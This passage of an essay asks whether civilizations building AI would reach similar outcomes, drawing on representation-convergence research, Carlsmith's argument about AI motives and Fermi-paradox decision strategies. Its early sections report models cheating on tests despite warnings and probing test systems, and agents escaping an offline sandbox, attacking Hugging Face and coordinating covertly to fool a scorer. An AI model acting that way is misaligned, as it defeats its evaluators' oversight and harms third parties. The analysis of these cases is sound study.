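Companies' models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Kouremetis's study changed only the instructions. Models told to solve each task legitimately kept cheating. When the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings increased the tendency in four. Models also switched from searching the web to probing the systems that ran the test.

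A warning reduced cheating on average, as almost anyone would have guessed, but it increased cheating in four of the 22 models. This is a reason to be modest about guessing whether an unusual human trait would raise or lower the risk from AI, since we cannot test that guess.

Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, as Faisal recounts. Two civilizations with nearly the same methods could therefore get quite different AI if only one of them caught the cheating early. But cheating may be so hard to prevent that most civilizations' models learn it, which would make their AI more alike.

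### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known case for convergence is based on the representations inside neural networks. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for inputs that it treats as similar. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. The shadows correspond to the training data, from which networks would increasingly recover the structure of the world that produced it.

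The numbers in two networks' lists have no common meaning, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the nearest other pictures according to a vision model, and the captions nearest to its own caption according to a language model trained only on text. If three of the ten nearest pictures match captions among the ten nearest, the score for that picture is 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average over all the pictures.

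Better language models matched the vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more kinds of task were also more similar to one another. But the highest match between vision and language models was only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbors in ten. Two unrelated models compared on 1,024 pictures would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance, so the highest match was about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real disagreement.

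"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence between AI models' representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer options. Larger models are better at finding the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many complicated ones that would fit the same data. The first cause should apply to any general-purpose AI, whoever builds it.

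Huh and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealized world. The proof concerns networks that learn to tell things that occur together from things paired at random. Such a network ends up measuring the similarity of two things, a and b, by

K(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant. Suppose it is raining in 10% of scenes, there are umbrellas in 5%, and both appear in 4%. Chance alone would put them together in 0.5% of scenes, so they occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, and K is log 8. If a camera and a written description both distinguish every event from every other, these probabilities are the same in pictures and in text. The two networks then learn the same K.

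The proof requires both networks to learn about the same events. Events have different probabilities on a planet without rain, even if its physics is the same as ours. Two species on different planets could therefore expect their AIs to have matching representations only for subjects they had in common, such as chemistry and arithmetic. The argument also weakens if the species' senses or instruments capture different information. Huh and colleagues found that language models matched vision models better when the captions were more detailed, as we would expect if this is true.

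"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that some convergence may come from the people building AI. Researchers often want AI to reason as humans do, and they favor designs that suit the available chips. Aliens would have their own preferences and chips, so convergence from these causes would not extend to their AI.

### What survives the criticism

Later tests in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers score higher on many measures, even if the lists are random noise. Deeper networks also have an advantage, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers mean more chances to match by luck.

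To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, recalculated the scores, and counted only similarity above this chance level. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between language ability and a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that better models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors but not on how far apart items are.

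Even the agreement on neighbors depends on how it is tested. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to millions and found that agreement between vision and language models dropped, partly because the test became stricter. The ten nearest items out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, but out of a million they are the nearest 0.001%. When the paper enlarged the neighborhood in proportion to the number of items, agreement stayed stable, so the models do seem to agree roughly on which items are similar.

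*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) defends a wider kind of convergence, in which models represent similar relations between items on large scales as well as small ones, though the exact distances match much less. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the large-scale measure mostly reflects whether models give each item the same single nearest neighbor. They also argue that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend. Overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model when they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones. It is therefore unsettled whether models are converging in their overall structure.

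Shi and colleagues also studied what repeats when the same network is retrained with different random numbers, much as Lenski's twelve flasks began with identical bacteria. In a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, the distances between items in the network's representation came out the same each time under some training procedures and varied with the random numbers under others. Their predictions held in the simple models they had analyzed mathematically, but several failed in ordinary trained networks. The experiments also measured only representations, not behavior.

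A shared picture of the world does not imply shared aims. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models from eight families. They split each model's layers at the point where its internal state first began to predict whether its answer would be correct. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the average similarity between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The models processed the problems in similar ways at first, then diverged as they worked towards an answer.

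Usama and Chang also found information about correctness that partly carried over from one model to another, but removing it changed only 1.5–5.5% of answers. In a separate comparison, untrained networks scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the networks' common design, which an alien species might not use. Gröger and colleagues found this similarity measure to be inflated, so the exact figures should be read with caution. The drop between earlier and later layers is more reliable, since both figures come from the same models.

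This research supports, at most, the claim that capable AIs on different planets might recognize many of the same categories. It doesn't show that they would share goals, because an AI that tried to protect its makers and one that tried to replace them would both need an accurate picture of those makers.

### Human data and the size of the target

Training on human writing might affect an AI's motives as well as its beliefs about the world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this in an essay on how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe. He is responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods give AI strange, inhuman drives that will be catastrophic in more powerful systems.

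Carlsmith points out that models begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early. Further training can then attach motives to those concepts. Evolution, by contrast, favored humans who passed on their genes but could not make them care about genetic fitness as such, because until recently no human had the concept. An AI can understand honesty without caring about it, so Carlsmith claims only that early understanding makes the concept more likely to shape what the AI wants.

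He adds that when today's models misbehave, they mostly do so for reasons people can recognize, such as trying to finish a task. The cheating in Gray Swan's and AISI's tests fits this explanation. He also thinks anyone who draws lessons from models' bad behavior should draw them from good behavior too. By that standard, the 99.2% of runs in which GPT-6.2 Astra did not cheat are also evidence. Even so, he finds it plausible that current models' motives would look very alien if we understood them properly.

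Alien AI could learn alien concepts from alien records, so human data does not by itself make humanity an exception. But Carlsmith's argument suggests that species with rich records of what they value have an advantage over species without them. Otherwise, it would be hard to judge which species this difference favors. He offers reasons and observations of human-built AI, but no comparison with AI trained without such records.

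Carlsmith's second argument bears more directly on whether transitions end the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares think a powerful AI that pursues slightly wrong goals as hard as it can would leave almost nothing of value. Carlsmith accepts this for AIs that optimize the long-term future without limit, but he thinks people should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Such an AI can have odd motives and still be safe, as long as they lead it to refuse to seize power in the situations it actually meets. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes no human would make.

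Suppose civilizations' methods scatter their AIs across a wide range of possible motives. If only one set of motives in a million is safe, nearly every civilization fails, however different their methods are, and failure is a convergent outcome. If half of the possible sets are safe, some civilizations succeed and others fail, and the details of their methods matter a great deal. Carlsmith's view implies that more sets of motives are safe, which makes a universal AI disaster less likely, but it doesn't show that safe motives are easy to produce. He expects alien motives to make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human AIs with such motives.

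### Decisions about which systems to release

Which systems people can use also depends on what each developer releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports the company's own safety assessments of GPT-6.2 Astra, which later had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. Other companies had released models that cheated in more than half of their runs, so any common industry limit on cheating was very loose.

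A cautious developer might hold back a model that a developer with lower standards or a closer rival would release. Release decisions are therefore a plausible reason for outcomes to differ between civilizations. They matter less if a single developer's reckless system can cause a disaster, because avoiding it then requires every developer to be careful.

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company uses it, so holding back its release doesn't remove the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped an environment meant to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

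The incident shows that agents will sometimes break out of a test to cheat on it, but people discovered what had happened and could respond. An AI transition could leave AI's makers unable to respond. A low cheating rate among systems that people can still withdraw is only indirect evidence of how AI would behave in that situation.

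## Whether an unusual path would take humanity out of the class

If many civilizations reached our stage and all of them failed to expand, humanity might still avoid the same outcome by deliberately doing something they did not. The blog post *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020) reports a lecture in which the economist James Miller compared us to a climber about to attempt a mountain who believes that everyone else who tried it died. The climber can't ask the dead what went wrong, but could take a different route. But earlier climbers may have believed the same thing and also looked for a different route.

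### Avoiding the obvious plans

Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, argue that the more likely it is that another civilization has tried a plan and failed, the less likely the plan is to work for us. Most civilizations will have tried the plans that are cheap, have few side effects and look likely to succeed. Because we see no sign of other civilizations, we should be less inclined to choose the plans we would otherwise prefer. Turchin and Yampolskiy quote this argument at length in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*.

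Suppose a cheap plan has an 80% chance of being sound, and that a sound plan works 90% of the time while an unsound one never works. A strange plan that nobody else would try has only a 30% chance of being sound. (All these figures are invented.)

| Civilizations that tried the cheap plan and failed | Chance that the cheap plan works for us | Chance that the strange plan works for us |
|---|---|---|
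| 0 | 72% | 27% |
| 1 | 26% | 27% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 27% |

One failure makes the two plans about equally good, and a second makes the strange one far better. But we have never seen anyone try either plan. If nobody came before us, as Sandberg and colleagues think quite possible, choosing the strange plan would cut our chance of success from 72% to 27%. If there were either no failures or two, the strange plan is better only if we are at least 66% sure there were two. Turchin and Yampolskiy similarly think their own proposal makes sense only for someone who is sure that other explanations of the silence are false.

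Miller and Felton also advise using knowledge that earlier civilizations could not have had. Their example is dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. If a civilization like ours could not have detected it a billion years ago, because the universe had not yet expanded enough, they say we should put extra resources into using it to get past the Great Filter.

The expansion of the universe began accelerating roughly six billion years ago, so astronomers a billion years ago could probably have detected the acceleration too. More importantly, it's hard to see how knowing about dark energy would help anyone stop a pandemic or keep control of an AI. Miller and Felton's suggestion that astronomers look for planets destroyed by physics experiments is more promising, because a ruined planet could show us what to avoid. Late civilizations also have more ruins to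 study than early ones did. But the remains of an AI disaster might be much harder to recognize from a distance than those of a physics experiment.

They also think the silence should make us slightly more willing to try building a self-improving superintelligence. Even a failed attempt might produce an AI that expands through the universe and destroys everything in its path, so attempts would probably have been visible whether they succeeded or failed. We see no such AI, so probably few civilizations have tried, whereas other plans may have failed many times without leaving any trace.

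This is a reason to think that few have tried the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan is safe. Something must also have kept earlier civilizations from trying it. If they all died in some other disaster shortly before they could build such an AI, we may die in the same way. And if failed AIs usually don't spread far from where they were built, many civilizations could have tried the plan and failed without our knowing.

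### Death in Damascus

In *Death in Damascus*, a story that the philosophers Gibbard and Harper used in 1978, a man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death knocks on his door there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew they would meet in Aleppo.

Gibbard and Harper then suppose that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies only if the book names the city he is in. Whichever city he chooses, his choice is strong evidence that the book names that city, so he will always have reason to wish he had chosen the other one.

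Carl Shulman argued in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012) that if the sky is silent because nearly all civilizations like ours fail, then they almost never adopt a strategy that works. Our adopting a strategy is therefore strong evidence that it will fail. To expect it to work, we would have to think it very good on its merits and also be very confident that hardly any other civilization had adopted one as good. Shulman thought a bizarre fluke might make such a strategy possible, but that knowing about the Great Filter would be too common to help.

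The comparison with Death is imperfect, because Death has predicted what the man will do, while a late filter need not involve any prediction. Armstrong points out in *The Great Filter isn't magic either* that if civilizations destroy themselves, something must cause it. A civilization that avoids the cause will survive, whatever its reasons. Unless others like us have tried our plan, we can't infer that it will fail, and the inference is strong only if many have tried it.

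### Choosing technologies at random

The man in Damascus could do better by tossing a coin to choose his city, but only if Death cannot predict how it will land. *Dicing with death*, a blog post about a version of the problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, explains that an unpredictable toss would cut his chance of dying from nearly 1 to 1/2.

In a 2018 post, which he and Yampolskiy later developed into their paper, Alexey Turchin (not the Turchin of the Seshat study) proposed that humanity do something similar. In his version, our being typical takes the place of Death's foresight. Civilizations that reason the same way from the same information will make the same fatal mistake, but random choices can differ from planet to planet. Humanity would therefore use a random generator to decide which technologies to develop or abandon, and might by chance abandon the one that would kill everybody.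 Turchin assumes that the whole world could agree to do this.

Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that humanity might give up nanotechnology, high-energy physics experiments or synthetic biology. The choice could also be between fast and slow progress, or between democracy and totalitarianism. They are reluctant to put AI on the list, because AI done right could deal with the other dangers and AI gone wrong could still spread through space. But they also consider that AI might always go rogue, kill everyone and later shut itself down. Abandoning AI would save us in that case, but it would be the fatal mistake if only AI can manage the other dangers.

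Turchin considers a case where 100 civilizations reached our stage before us and all of them died. If choosing a path at random saved one civilization in ten, we would expect about ten survivors. He therefore thinks random choice can save at most about one in 100. Each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possible paths, so seven choices give 128 paths, slightly more than the number of predecessors. If only one path is safe, the chance of finding it at random is 1/128, or about 0.8%.

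The next table shows why he needs about seven choices. It gives the chance that 100 civilizations would all fail if each picked a path at random and only one path was safe:

| Yes-or-no choices | Possible paths | Chance of picking the safe one | Chance that all 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 1 in 630,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 4% |
| 7 | 128 | 0.8% | 46% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 91% |

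The limit of about 1% applies only if the earlier civilizations also chose at random. If all 100 followed the obvious path and died from the same technology, a single coin toss about that technology could give us a 50% chance of survival. Random choice would then work much better than Turchin's figure suggests, because no earlier civilization would have tried it.

Random choices can also be dangerous. Suppose one technology is fatal to develop and two others are fatal to give up. A civilization that tosses a coin for each has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. Turchin recognized that if nearly every civilization chose this way, the random choices could be what killed them. He suggested first tossing a coin to decide whether to choose at random or follow the plan that looks best. About half of all civilizations would then follow the best-looking plan, so random choices alone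 could not explain the silence. But a civilization that tosses this first coin gets the average of its survival chances under the two options, which can't exceed its chance under the better one.

### The exam question

Vladimir Slepnev objected in a comment on the post that we should avoid the choices earlier civilizations probably made, not choose at random. Suppose you are the second student to take an exam whose only question is which fruit the examiner is thinking of. The first student was as smart as you and failed. That student probably said "apple", so you should say something else. If N students have failed, you should avoid the N most likely answers.

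Turchin replied that civilizations, unlike the students, don't know their place in line. If every civilization guesses that about 100 came before it, they will all avoid the same 100 answers and give the same wrong answer.

Slepnev at first insisted that there must still be a single best answer, because choosing at random between answers only averages their chances of being right. He withdrew the objection when he concluded that updateless decision theory would tell you to choose at random if you were equally likely to be the first or second student and learned only that, if you were second, the first one had failed. Under this theory, you follow the rule that would have looked best before you learned anything about your own situation.

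The case is easy to calculate if there are only two fruits. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is apple and a 40% chance that it is banana, and that the second student takes the exam only if the first fails:

| Rule that both students follow | Chance that one of them passes |
|---|---|
| Always say banana | 40% |
| Always say apple | 60% |
| Say apple with a 60% chance, otherwise banana | 76% |
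| The first says apple and the second says banana | 100% |

Slepnev's averaging argument would be correct if the other student's answer were fixed, but both students follow the same rule, so if it makes one say "apple" every time, the other does too. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends a related theory, on which you should choose as if you were also choosing for anyone who reasons exactly as you do.

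The last rule in the table is the best, but the students can use it only if they know who is first. Turchin suggested that civilizations might use the age of the universe as a counter, with later ones choosing less obvious plans. For this to work well, they would need to know roughly how many civilizations had come before them at each date, which we don't know.

Even a civilization that knew how many others had failed before it might not gain much. Turchin and Yampolskiy estimate that if 100 have failed and we choose the 101st plan on a list ranked from best to worst, our chance of success is below 1 in 101, and probably far below. If each plan were 10% less likely to work than the one before it, the 101st would have about 1/38,000 of the first plan's chance.

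### Others who tried to be different

All of this advice starts from the observation that we see no sign of alien civilizations, which earlier civilizations could presumably have made too. Armstrong describes the resulting regress. Other civilizations probably also thought of the Great Filter and changed their plans, and it didn't save them, so perhaps we need to try something different from what they tried. But they could have thought of that as well, and so on without end.

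Armstrong replies that the regress matters only if civilizations act on such arguments, and he asks whether people who take the Great Filter seriously run our world or are ever likely to. He seems right that humanity hardly acts on these arguments. Writers have discussed the silence for decades, but it plays almost no part in governments' or companies' decisions about AI. Shulman could still be right that most civilizations know about the Great Filter, since knowing about it is much easier than changing a civilization's plans because of it.

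How much this reply helps depends on how many civilizations there have been. If one in 1,000 civilizations acts on the argument and 100 came before us, probably none of them acted on it. If a million came before us, about 1,000 acted on it, and all of those still failed.

Our own success in acting on the argument would also be evidence that doing so is less rare. Suppose we think it equally likely that one civilization in ten acts on it and that one in 1,000 does. If humanity then acts on it, the odds become 100 to 1 in favor of the higher rate. Armstrong accepts this point. He writes that, ideally, powerful people would take the argument seriously and we would have evidence that they were hard to persuade. He adds that whenever we achieve something that would be unlikely if there were a late filter, we should become less confident that there is one.

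### Which differences would help

A deliberate difference takes humanity out of the class of civilizations that failed only if few of them tried it, it affects whatever made them fail, and it doesn't create an equally serious danger. Deliberate differences have an advantage over those a species merely happens to have, because we can choose a plan that we expect to reduce a danger. But other civilizations could choose their plans for the same reason.

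Armstrong mentions sending a massive signal across the galaxy as a way to break the symmetry with civilizations that stayed silent. We have detected no such signal, so few nearby civilizations can have sent one recently. But a signal would do nothing to prevent an AI disaster or a nuclear war on Earth. Paul Almond, whom Turchin and Yampolskiy quote, suggested staying hidden from other civilizations that have the same policy. If we chose this policy, that would be some evidence that others like us had chosen it too and were alive but hidden. It would not protect us from dangers on Earth either. Garrett noted that settling other planets might make us safer, though a hostile AI could perhaps follow the settlers.

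A more relevant plan would be to delay building AI more capable than humans until researchers can reliably check its goals. This could help if misaligned AI is what stops civilizations, but not if they usually die in nuclear wars first. Waiting would also expose humanity to other dangers for longer. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of destruction each year, a 50-year delay adds about a 5% chance of destruction. That would be worth accepting if the delay cut AI risk from 90% to 50%, but not if it cut it only from 3% to 2%.

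Waiting is an obvious idea, so many civilizations have probably thought of it. Far fewer may have managed it, because every rival has a reason to go ahead while the others wait. So an obvious plan that is very hard to carry out may be a better choice than a clever one that any civilization could adopt once it thought of it. But if rivalry kept most other civilizations from waiting, it could easily keep humanity from waiting too.
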